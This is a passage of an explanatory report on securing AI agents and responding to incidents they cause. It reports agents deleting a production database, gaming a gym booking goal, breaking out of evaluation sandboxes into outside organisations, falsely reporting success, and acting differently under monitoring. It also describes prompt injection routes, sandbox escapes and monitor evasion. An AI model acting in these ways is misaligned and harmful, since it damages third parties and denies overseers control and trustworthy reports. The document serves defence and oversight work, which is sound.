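The intersection rule would have blocked the deletion, but Railway could not apply it. PocketOS had the right to delete its own database, so the user's rights did not rule out the action. The token did not identify the agent or its task, and Railway had no other way to narrow the permission. If the token had worked only for domains, as Crane assumed, Railway would have rejected the call even if the agent had made the same mistake.

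Some of the measures that NIST and the Five Eyes agencies recommend would have done little on their own to prevent the PocketOS deletion. The deletion took nine seconds, so a token that expired after ten minutes would still have worked if PocketOS had created it just before. A separate identity for the agent would not have helped either, because the agent used a credential that belonged to something else. NIST warns that even a strictly limited agent may find an abandoned credential and use it to gain further privileges. A company therefore has to keep other credentials out of the agent's reach, for instance by running the agent in a sandbox that contains only the files for its task.

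Written instructions did not prevent the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed and had broken its rules, and it quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. A model's explanation of its actions is weak evidence of why it acted. The quoted rule also concerned git, a program for managing code, so it arguably did not cover a call to Railway. A narrower token would have made the deletion impossible, whereas even a better rule would only have made it less likely.

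Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Railway already delayed deletions, but calls to its API bypassed the delay. Railway now delays API deletions by 48 hours too. The delay protects customers even when the caller has every permission, whether that caller is an AI agent or a careless employee.

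A newer model showed the same kind of confusion. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. A company can prevent this by giving the agent a credential that works only in the test environment, so the agent does not have to recognise which environment it is in.

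### Harmful use of necessary permissions

Such a restriction is possible only when the agent can do its task without the dangerous permission. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system "without authorizing everything it might do there". Narrower permissions reduce the unauthorized actions an agent can take but cannot eliminate them, because the same action can be right in one case and harmful in another.

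Suppose the company with the procurement agent repairs every fault in the scenario. The agent can now pay only approved suppliers, and no more than £5,000 at a time. An attacker breaks into an approved supplier's email account and sends a £4,000 invoice for goods the supplier never delivered. The employee who assigned the task is allowed to approve such payments, the agent's grant includes them, and the task is to pay outstanding invoices. The intersection of the three therefore permits the payment, and the logs record it correctly.

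More detailed permissions help somewhat. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token describe a specific action, such as one payment of a stated amount to a stated account. This would stop the agent from paying anybody else, but somebody still has to confirm that the invoice is genuine before the token is issued. The company could do this by comparing invoices with delivery records, a long-established accounting control.

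Permissions that are harmless separately can also cause damage together. An agent that answers questions from the public about a program may need to read a private repository and post replies on a public page. An attacker who hides a prompt injection in a question could make the agent post the private code, using only the permissions it needs for its task. To prevent this, the company needs a rule about where information from the repository may go, as well as rules about which systems the agent may use.

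An agent can misuse a permission it needs even when no attacker is involved. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season. An agent that manages files on such a server may need to delete some of them, and a permission check cannot always distinguish an old draft from the only finished copy.

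ASD's ACSC and its partners add human approval to these controls for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On that advice, the company in their scenario should not let an agent approve payments by itself, even if every permission is set correctly.

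## Running an agent: tools, logs and human approval

Permissions and approval rules work only if software enforces them each time an agent acts. The harness, which is the software around the model, does most of this enforcement. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the harness as a layer of governance as well as engineering.

### What the harness can enforce

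In a shop's complaints agent, the model can output a call to the refund tool, but the harness has to run it. The harness can first check that the agent is allowed to use the tool, that the order belongs to the customer who complained, and that the amount is under a limit. It can then run the call, refuse it, or hold it for a person to review. The harness makes these checks without using the model, so a prompt injection that changes the model's output does not change the checks.

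Instructions in the system prompt offer no such protection. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports advice from specialists at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They write that "the model is never the control". They consider *default deny* the most critical pattern, in which the harness blocks every tool call that no rule expressly allows. The rules still need care, as the exemption for *ping* in Claude Code's harness showed.

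The same specialists warn against letting the same agent access sensitive data, read untrusted content and communicate with outsiders. The complaints agent does all three, since it looks up orders, reads strangers' emails and writes replies. The shop could instead use three components, one to extract the order number from the email, one to look up the order and one to fill in a standard reply. At worst, an injection could then make the first component return the wrong order number.

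In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice specifically on harnesses. It reported that a well-engineered harness can matter as much as the model on tests of cyber security skill, so mid-tier models can match the best ones. The directorate mainly meant to encourage defenders who lack access to the most advanced models. The finding also means that a test of the model alone is a poor guide to what an agent can do, and that an operator who changes the harness has a new system to evaluate.

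In September, ASD's ACSC followed with guidance on how the harness influences security, governance and operational risk. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the directorate urges organisations to put controls in the harness. This is practical advice even for readers who are more hopeful that prompt injection can be fixed, because few operators can retrain a model but most can configure the software around it.

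A harness can also enforce every rule correctly and still fail to contain the agent. The SC Media commentary *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* mentions seven case studies in which agents in popular coding tools escaped their sandboxes through trusted software outside the sandbox. For example, a harness might let an agent write files only in one project folder, but if another program later runs those files with the developer's full rights, the agent has in effect acquired those rights. The operator therefore has to consider every system that acts on the agent's output, as well as the agent's own tools.

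### Tools and other agents

The harness gives the model a written description of each tool, and the model uses these descriptions to choose a tool. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that models are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. An attacker who describes a currency converter as "the most trusted and accurate" may therefore get the model to use it instead of a better one. The agencies recommend a standard format for descriptions that avoids persuasive language. An operator can also write its own descriptions instead of using the supplier's.

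Attackers may publish a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name, which the agencies call *squatting*. Some tools also load new packages while they run, so the code that runs may differ from the code that staff reviewed. The agencies advise operators to allow only listed tools, in listed versions, and to check them regularly.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, observes that once an organisation has one agent, there is little barrier to having many. An organisation with several agents also has to protect the messages between them. An outsider who can reach these messages may read, alter or replay them. Encryption and authentication prevent much of this, but authentication only establishes who sent a message, so an agent that an attacker has compromised can still send false messages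 under a valid identity.

The agencies therefore suggest having redundant agents check one another's outputs, and requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three agents wrongly approves a harmful action 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three approve it only once in 8,000 cases. If they run the same model and read the same misleading text, they may fail together, and the rate could stay close to 5%.

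### How a failure spreads

ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrate these structural risks with three agents that plan work, retrieve information and execute tasks. The agents delegate to one another and choose tools without strong checks. If a manufacturer used them to settle warranty claims, the agencies' scenario might unfold like this:

1. A small flaw in the coordinating software makes the planning agent treat finished subtasks as unfinished. It keeps making new plans and handing vague subtasks to the other two.
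2. The extra messages and tool calls strain the system until some requests fail.
3. The retrieval agent cannot reach the sales records and makes up a purchase date. The execution agent accepts it as true.
4. An agent looks for another way to confirm the date and selects an outside tool that happens to be malicious.
5. The tool's reply contains instructions, which take over one of the agents.
6. The other agents trust the compromised one. It spreads more false information and gets access to confidential documents in the company's retrieval store, the collection from which the agents fetch background material.

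The first three steps involve no attacker. An ordinary bug and the model's tendency to fill gaps by making up plausible information cause the system to lose availability, then integrity. The attacker only has to publish a tool and wait for an agent to choose it.

The guide's recommendations would interrupt the sequence at different points. A limit on planning, or on how many calls a task may make, would stop it at the first or second step. An agent that had to stop and ask a person when records were unavailable would not invent the date. A list of approved tools would exclude the tool, and narrower access would protect the documents. The early measures are the easiest to enforce because conventional software can count repeated plans, while the later steps require somebody to judge whether a message is true or a tool is trustworthy.

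This system can fail even if no single part is badly broken, so testing each agent separately could miss the problem. The agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for examining how components control one another. An analyst lists each command, such as the planning agent handing over a subtask, and asks when giving it, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time would be dangerous. This analysis could have revealed the endless replanning before the manufacturer deployed the agents.

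### Reconstructing an agent's actions

When an agent pays a wrong refund, an investigator needs a log of what the customer wrote, what else was in the model's context, and which versions of the model and harness were running. The log should also contain the exact tool call, the rule or person that allowed it, and the result. If several agents took part, their entries should share a task number. Investigators can't rely on running the agent again, because it may act differently.

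ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend recording prompts, tool calls, memory use, the model's reasoning, decisions and actions, and any changes to an agent's privileges. They acknowledge that this produces very large logs with a lot of repetition. A shop could keep the full context for refunds and other consequential actions and a shorter record for simple look-ups.

A model's own account of what it did is weak evidence. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, one security executive says that an agent may delete data or bypass a control and then report that the task went fine. Models can be wrong about what happened, and developers train them to produce text that people rate highly, which is not the same as training them to report accurately. The agencies also warn that some systems have misrepresented their actions or behaved differently under evaluation.

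A model's stated reasoning is still worth logging, because a mismatch between what the agent said it would do and what the harness recorded can reveal a problem. For this comparison to work, the harness and outside services must produce the record and, as with the firewall logs, keep it where the agent cannot change it. Tools may act where the operator cannot monitor them, so the shop should also compare its log with its payment provider's. A refund that appears only in the provider's records suggests the agent bypassed the harness.

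### Gaps in monitoring

Logs are useful during an incident only if a person or program is watching them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops in 2025, a review of 87 papers, and the views of about 200 outside experts and staff of more than ten federal agencies. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and that it was often unclear what to measure or what to do after a monitor found an anomaly.

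Two of the gaps are particularly serious for agents. The first is that systems spread over many machines produce fragmented logs, and communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same moment. An investigator may be unable to tell which of two agents acted first. The second is deception, the only barrier Rao and colleagues list specifically under security monitoring. If a system behaves well when it detects monitoring, a clean record is weak evidence of how it behaves at other times.

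Some obstacles are more organisational than technical. Monitoring costs money, qualified staff are scarce, and employees use AI services on personal accounts that their employer cannot see. Detailed logs can also infringe users' privacy. Rao and colleagues report what experts consider difficult, but they do not measure how often monitoring fails or rank the problems by the harm they cause.

Detection software also needs time to learn how a new agent normally behaves. The specialists from AWS and SANS advise collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules, beginning with the riskiest agents. Help Net Security points out that those agents are running throughout this period. An operator can reduce the risk by restricting what the agents may do in the meantime.

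### Starting small

The agencies recommend introducing agents in phases and giving them more access and autonomy only as evidence accumulates. In a notice of 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses. The shop could first let its complaints agent propose refunds for staff to pay. Later it might let the agent pay refunds of up to £20 by itself, but it would withdraw that permission if errors increased.

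The agencies do not say how much evidence justifies each step, but the shop can use simple statistics to get a rough idea. If staff check 300 proposed refunds and find no serious error, the error rate is probably below 1%, because an agent with a 1% rate would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This estimate holds only if later complaints resemble the earlier ones and nobody is trying to deceive the agent. A new model, harness or tool weakens the evidence, so the shop would have to repeat at least part of the trial.

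Operators also need a way to stop an agent and undo what it has done. A stop button only prevents further actions, and nobody would have pressed one in the nine seconds it took to delete the PocketOS database. Operators therefore have to make actions reversible in advance, for instance by delaying deletions, holding payments until the evening, or keeping backups that the agent's credentials cannot reach.

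Even a trivial task can have consequences that an agent cannot undo. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change.

Australia's guidance on agents in government also recommends rollback, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. It recommends clear human accountability as well, with a person either *in the loop*, approving actions before they happen, or *on the loop*, watching the agent and able to intervene. Being on the loop is adequate only if the action is slow or reversible.

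### Reviewing 500 calls a day

ASD's ACSC and its partners call for human approval of high-impact actions, including resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The specialists from AWS and SANS add that a high-impact action should go to a person however confident the system is.

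Suppose an agent makes 500 tool calls a day and ten of them (2%) need review. At three minutes each, a reviewer can check those ten in half an hour, but finding them is difficult. If the harness's rules catch 90% of the calls that need review but also flag 10% of the other 490, the reviewer receives nine calls that need review and 49 that do not, and one call that needed review goes ahead without it.

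| What the person reviews | Requests a day | Time at three minutes each | Calls that needed review but got none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 500 | 25 hours | 0 |
| Calls flagged by imperfect rules | 58 | 2 hours 54 minutes | 1 |
| Only the calls that need review | 10 | 30 minutes | 0 |

Reviewing every call would take more than three full-time employees, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. Reviewing only the 58 flagged calls is manageable with one agent, but with 20 such agents it would take 58 hours a day.

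Most calls that need review are also harmless. If one in 50 of them would cause damage, the agent attempts about one harmful call per working week, while the reviewer sees roughly 290 requests. A person who has approved hundreds of requests in a row may stop reading them closely. If the rules flag 90% of harmful calls and the reviewer notices only half of those, the rules and reviewer together stop 45% of harmful calls.

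Better approval rules help more than additional reviewers. If a shop requires approval for every refund above £100, the harness can identify those calls exactly by comparing two numbers. Errors arise when the need for review depends on context, such as whether deleting a log is related to installing a patch. Operators can therefore base as many approval rules as possible on amount, destination or type of action.

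The reviewer should also see the call the harness is about to run, including the recipient and the amount, not only the model's summary of it. Otherwise, an injection that deceives the agent could deceive the reviewer too.

### Whether a person can stay involved at every step

US officials disagreed about human oversight at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let the tools work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

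The best argument for Phogat's view is that some mistakes harm people before anyone can correct them. A border agency that wrongly releases law enforcement information cannot take it back, even if it later finds the error in a log. Requiring approval also makes a particular person responsible for the decision.

Rojas bases his case on the arithmetic. An agency without enough staff may keep a reviewer in name only, and its managers may then give the agent more access because they believe someone is checking it. However, his alternative depends on continuous monitoring, which has the gaps that Rao and colleagues describe, and on reports that may come from the agent itself.

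The two positions are closer than they sound if "in the loop" means approving consequential actions rather than every tool call. In the example, an agency could have a person approve the ten consequential calls and rely on permissions and monitoring for the other 490. The disagreement remains for agents whose calls are nearly all consequential. An agency running such an agent would have to pay for enough reviewers or give the agent less to do.

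The evidence on approval fatigue is mostly expert opinion. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems, and participants in their workshops mentioned the cost of human review. They discuss alert fatigue only when covering user feedback, since users tend to ignore pop-up surveys. This evidence doesn't measure how often a reviewer approves a harmful action after hours of harmless ones, so the 50% in the example is an assumption. An operator can measure the rate for its own staff by occasionally inserting a harmful test request that the harness will never carry out.

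### Whether "low-risk only" fits current use

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, but many organisations have evidently gone beyond that already. The same agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical capabilities. ITPro describes agents that can change code, user accounts and system configurations, and others connected to email and finance systems.

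In their other recommendations, the agencies also assume that agents will do riskier work. They ask for both a person's approval and agreement among several agents before high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. In its July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate calls agents a potential "force multiplier for cyber defenders", and defending a network usually requires sensitive access. The advice to limit agents to low-risk work makes more sense as a starting point than as a permanent limit, and the agencies themselves conclude by recommending that organizations begin with low-risk tasks and expand gradually.

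Read that way, the rule is still demanding for organisations whose agents already have broad access. They would have to remove permissions that staff now depend on, then restore them one at a time as tests and logs justified it. They would also have to judge risk by what an agent can access rather than by how risky its task sounds. Booking a gym class sounds low-risk, but the assistant that did it could also change other customers' places.

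## When the agent itself causes the incident

In an ordinary cyber incident, someone attacks a system, and responders work out how the intruder got in, shut them out and repair the damage. An AI agent can also cause an incident without any intruder, and it may damage a third party's system while its operator's own systems keep working normally.

Older official definitions cover such cases poorly. In 2024, CISA held an exercise on AI incidents with more than 50 experts from government and industry. According to SecurityWeek, the exercise dealt with events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that it enables or creates, or of the information they hold. Under this definition, an agent's break-in to another company's server would not count as an incident if the AI system itself was unharmed.

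US law defines an incident more broadly, to include violations of security and acceptable use policies. This can cover employees who misuse their access, whom companies call *insider threats*. In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, an executive at the security company DTEX predicts that agents will become a bigger insider threat as businesses adopt them. Comparing agents to employees helps companies decide what to restrict and monitor, but it helps less with prevention, because an employee who breaks a rule usually knows the rule and fears punishment, while an agent may break it just to complete the task.

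### The gym booking of August 2026

An AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes outside the permitted period and took another customer off a waiting list, with no attacker involved. The Australian Signals Directorate pointed out that the assistant had done what the user asked, but in a way the user had not explicitly approved, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026).

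The directorate calls this *specification gaming*, when an agent finds a shortcut or loophole that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended. If the instruction was "get me into Tuesday's class", the agent could satisfy it by waiting for a free place or by removing the next person in the queue. The user could add a rule against touching other people's bookings, but nobody can list every unacceptable method in advance. Developers face the same difficulty in training. If they reward a model for passing a test, a trick that gets round the test earns the same reward as a real solution.

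The gym's records changed without its permission, so it suffered a breach of integrity whatever the user intended. The directorate therefore advises users to review an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other people or outside services. It also advises organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly and on a large scale.

The second piece of advice is probably more dependable. A user may see only the final booking confirmation, but the gym's software can reject any booking outside the permitted period and let only staff or the customer concerned remove a name from the list. Those checks would also stop a dishonest customer who isn't using AI.

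### Laboratory agents that reached outside systems

AI developers test what new models can do on difficult cyber security tasks, often with some safeguards switched off. During one of these tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet, according to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by the Lebanese news site Lebanon24.

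The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. MIT Technology Review reported that the agents were looking for solutions to problems they could not solve, and that OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it. Storing the answers more securely would remove one reason to break in, but it would not deter agents trying to learn how the test was scored. In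 both accounts, the agents were trying to do well on the test and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the evaluations dated back to April, at least three months before the disclosure, and that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

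Such delays were not unusual. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, cites delays of 72 days, 84 days and about four months in the year's incidents. Developers have difficulty detecting such incidents because a successful evaluation and a real intrusion can look alike in their records. In both, an agent breaks into a computer, and the developer has to notice that the computer belonged to somebody else.

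In a July test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access and disabled some of the developers' safeguards. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* summarises the results. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world, across 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm in any run.

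That is about one run in twelve. Lebanon24 mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. The figures are compatible because the institute designed its test to show the most the agents could do, while the laboratory could count only the incidents it noticed. Neither rate applies to ordinary products, but a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of evaluations can expect even a very rare failure to happen several times.

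### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, a 14-page document of voluntary practices. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as singling out unreleased agents that run with reduced safeguards.

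Companies that only use agents may apply the practices too. The news site CyberScoop described the document as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes in which developers test models. This is more accurate than a legal analysis in the National Law Review, which calls it the first government effort to help designers and deployers of agents reduce their risks and overlooks the Five Eyes guide of May 2026.

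The agencies define an "SI control incident" by four conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. One or more agents take a significant action.
2. The action is "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.
3. The action compromises a policy, control or security measure, which may be explicit or implicit.
4. The operator imposed that measure to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

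A "near-miss" is an event that carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. An agent that tries to leave its sandbox and fails would be an example. The agencies' examples of control incidents include moving physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outsiders and making financial transactions, so the harm need not be digital. They also include exploiting a weakness that a person created by mistake, which means an incident can still count even if laboratory staff misconfigured the test.

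The ten practices follow five stages:

| Stage | Practice | Examples of what the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place | Least privilege; machines that serve for one run only; network access limited to listed addresses, through a monitored gateway |
| Prepare | 2. Make staff and the organisation ready | Drills, severity scores and outside auditors; no run starts until senior leaders accept the risk |
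| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Watch the model, harness, host machine and network |
| Detect | 4. Test and protect the monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs; simulate attacks on the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect and analyse evidence | Keep model weights, environments, time-stamped logs and refused tool calls |
| Respond | 6. Stop the activity | Shut down the affected agents automatically; pause similar ones; revoke credentials they accessed |
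| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Rebuild from verified copies; replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with those affected | Notify every party whose systems the agents compromised; share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Notify the government | Meet legal duties; then volunteer details of control incidents and near-misses |
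| Report | 10. Inform the public | Share details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

The agencies based the table on NIST's general incident guidance, and much of it would apply to an ordinary intrusion. The main difference is that they treat the operator's own agent as a likely intruder. They advise building controls on the assumption that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

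Because of this assumption, the agencies ask operators to guard particularly against an agent copying model weights, since a copy on another machine would keep running after staff shut down the original. They are equally concerned about *unmonitored inference*, in which someone or something runs the model where no monitor records it. To detect agents that have left their permitted area, operators can plant *canaries*, such as a decoy password that no legitimate task requires. If anything uses the password, staff know that an agent or intruder is somewhere it shouldn't be.

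A second model that checks an agent's output can itself be compromised by an injection, so the agencies advise treating everything the agent writes as a possible attack on the monitor. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the agencies prefer several monitoring models, ideally from different families. During an investigation, people should also verify the key facts, and models from outside the agent's family should cross-check them.

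The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems test the controls before operators use them. Because an AI system that simulates attacks could exceed its task, the agencies say operators should use one for testing only where its out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

The most specialised advice concerns incidents during training. In reinforcement learning, a developer runs a model on many tasks and adjusts its weights so that actions that earned a high score become more likely. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox and finds the answers may earn a high score. If the developer then continues training as usual, the next adjustment makes the model more likely to break out again.

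Penalising a model for breaking out of its sandbox during training may teach it to break out in ways that the monitors miss. Suppose 100 training runs include a break-out and the monitors catch 60 of them. If the developer penalises only those 60, the other 40 keep their high scores, and the model may learn to favour break-outs that go undetected. The agencies ask for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. A developer might, for example, restore weights saved before the incident, repair the sandbox and discard the affected runs. It would still have to decide what to do about runs that the monitors never flagged.

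Replaying an incident can show that the new controls would have stopped the agent's original actions, but an agent facing those controls might try something else. Under the practices on preparation, one risk assessment can cover many runs. This saves a lot of work when the runs are alike, but the assessment could miss a configuration mistake in a single run, and the errors Anthropic disclosed were roughly of this kind. Automatically checking each run's network settings just before it starts would help.

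### Testing the definition on four cases

An agent sorting email might read an instruction that an attacker injected into a message, and forward confidential files. The attacker directed that action, so it was not "uninstructed", and the event is an ordinary cyber security incident with the agent as a tool. The same applies to the insider who had an agent delete firewall logs. But if the attacker asked only for the files, and the agent disabled a monitor to send them, nobody directed the second action, and it could be a control incident inside a conventional one.

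An attacker could plant a backdoor by poisoning a model's training data so that the model copies customer records whenever a certain phrase appears. The National Law Review reports that the agencies exclude the actions of an intentionally backdoored model from control incidents, again because an adversary arranged them. Staff would at first see an agent copying records for no apparent reason, as they would in a control incident. They might need weeks of work on the weights and training data to tell the two apart, and they might miss a subtle backdoor altogether.

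The Hugging Face attack, in which agents gamed their goal, meets all four conditions. The agents' actions were significant, neither OpenAI nor an adversary had directed them, and they defeated the isolation OpenAI had meant to impose. For Hugging Face it was also an ordinary intrusion, so one event can be a control incident for the operator and a cyber security incident for the victim.

The gym booking is less clear. Nobody told the assistant to remove another customer, but the booking period was the gym's rule, and the definition concerns measures the operator imposed. The case qualifies only if the user, or the company that ran the assistant, had an implicit policy against interfering with other people's bookings, as most people would say they did. Even then, a lost place on a waiting list may not be "significant".

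Suppose an administrator tells an agent to free up space on a server, and it deletes the only copy of last year's accounts. The administrator did order it to delete something. If a written company rule required staff to keep the accounts, the agent violated an explicit policy. Otherwise, whether it violated policy depends on what the order implied, and reasonable people may disagree. One workable test is whether a competent new employee would have known not to delete the file without asking.

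Eurasia Review argues for separating these cases because they call for different remedies, though it accepts that the visible results may be the same. After an injection, the operator looks for the attacker and closes the route the text came through. When an agent has gamed its goal, there is no attacker to find, so the operator has to examine the agent's training, instructions and containment.

The strongest objection to this classification is that responders seldom know the cause when they have to act. An expert at the identity security company BeyondTrust makes this point in an article the company sponsored on BleepingComputer, according to a summary by Lebanon24. Investigators start with an identity, its permissions and a record of actions, and they usually don't know the agent's reasons. This is a good argument for postponing the classification, but the classification is still useful.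 In all four cases, staff can stop the agent, revoke its credentials and preserve the evidence, then decide what kind of incident it was.

The decision may matter a great deal to the companies involved. The National Law Review expects the definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence parties demand in lawsuits. In the case of the deleted accounts, the company that gave the order would prefer to call the action uninstructed, while the agent's supplier would prefer to say the agent followed the order.

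### Laboratories and the people harmed

Parnes, a co-founder of a security company, made the sharpest criticism of the practices in December 2026, writing that they leave victims exposed. In his view, the document serves the laboratories that run the agents more than the organisations the agents reach. He also objects that it leaves out the *identity layer*, meaning the accounts, keys and tokens an agent uses to get into somebody else's system.

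Under the document's eighth practice, laboratories should notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, including third parties that were only a step on the way to the final target. They should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own incident responders. Many victims of ordinary intrusions never receive this much information, because criminals don't give them records of the attack.

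The BeyondTrust expert considers identity the strongest part of the document, although the agencies rarely use the word. Limiting privileges, revoking credentials and keeping tamper-resistant logs all concern who can do what, and who did it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the agencies also refer readers to the NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. Parnes and BeyondTrust both sell security products, so neither is a neutral judge of how much attention identity deserves.

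This reply addresses the complaint about identity better than the one about victims. A laboratory can revoke its own agent's credentials within minutes, but it cannot revoke somebody else's key. For example, the BleepingComputer article reports that in October 2026 OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their access keys for outside AI providers had leaked. OpenCode said the leak affected 1.4% of users, and some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider that issued a key could cancel it, and the account holder who needed to request this might not know about the leak.

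A control incident can leave a victim in the same position. If an agent has copied a company's keys, shutting down the agent does not make them safe again. The company has to replace them itself, and a 72-day delay in telling it leaves the stolen keys usable for that long. Prompt notification is therefore part of containing the damage, but it is voluntary under the practices and cannot begin until the laboratory discovers what its agent did.

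Organisations can prepare for such incidents without waiting for the laboratories. One item in a SANS readiness check is whether a company's response plan covers a breach of its systems by a vendor's internal test. The plan should state whom to call, what to request and what obligations the company has to its customers. The company could ask the laboratory for the times of the intrusion, the accounts involved, the data the agents copied and anything they left behind.

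Agents can request many commands for each prompt, which makes it even more important for logs to separate an agent's actions from its user's. In research that BeyondTrust cites, coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to roughly 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten per prompt.

### Other frameworks for AI incidents

The October practices cover a narrow group of events, and most other incident frameworks begin with attacks. The general guidance beneath the practices is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, which NIST published in April 2025 for every organisation's response team. It treats incident response as part of everyday cyber risk management. It is a sensible base for the practices, but it covers cyber security incidents of all kinds rather than agents in particular.

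*AI Incident Response* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, builds on the same guidance. It divides duties between providers and consumers of AI and includes playbooks for attacks such as poisoning and prompt injection. A company that suspects a prompt injection would find it more directly useful than the October practices, whose central definition excludes that case.

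In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, uses a wider definition. It divides AI incidents into intentional ones, such as poisoning and model extraction, and unintentional ones, such as data drift, user error and unauthorised decisions by the system. Control incidents would mostly fall into the second group. The scheme is easy to understand, but it groups an agent that breaks out of a sandbox with a model that has slowly become less accurate, and the two need very different responses.

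NIST plans to bring these subjects closer together. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at NIST's workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, treats attacks on AI and its misuse or malfunction as separate lines of work. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST now intends to update its general guidance with a Part A on cyber security incidents involving AI, and is considering a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Until Part B exists, a company whose deployed agent misbehaves has to adapt advice written for attacks or for laboratories.

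The need is probably considerable. IT Brew cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident related to agents. The figure is self-reported and is not a count of control incidents, but it suggests that many organisations besides laboratories are affected.

The more than 400 participants in the NIST workshop identified several problems that Part B would have to address. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent that can still reach other tools and services. Participants therefore discussed containing an agent by withdrawing its permissions. They also wanted contracts to specify when a vendor must notify its customers of an incident, which would mean that at least those customers didn't have to rely on voluntary notification.

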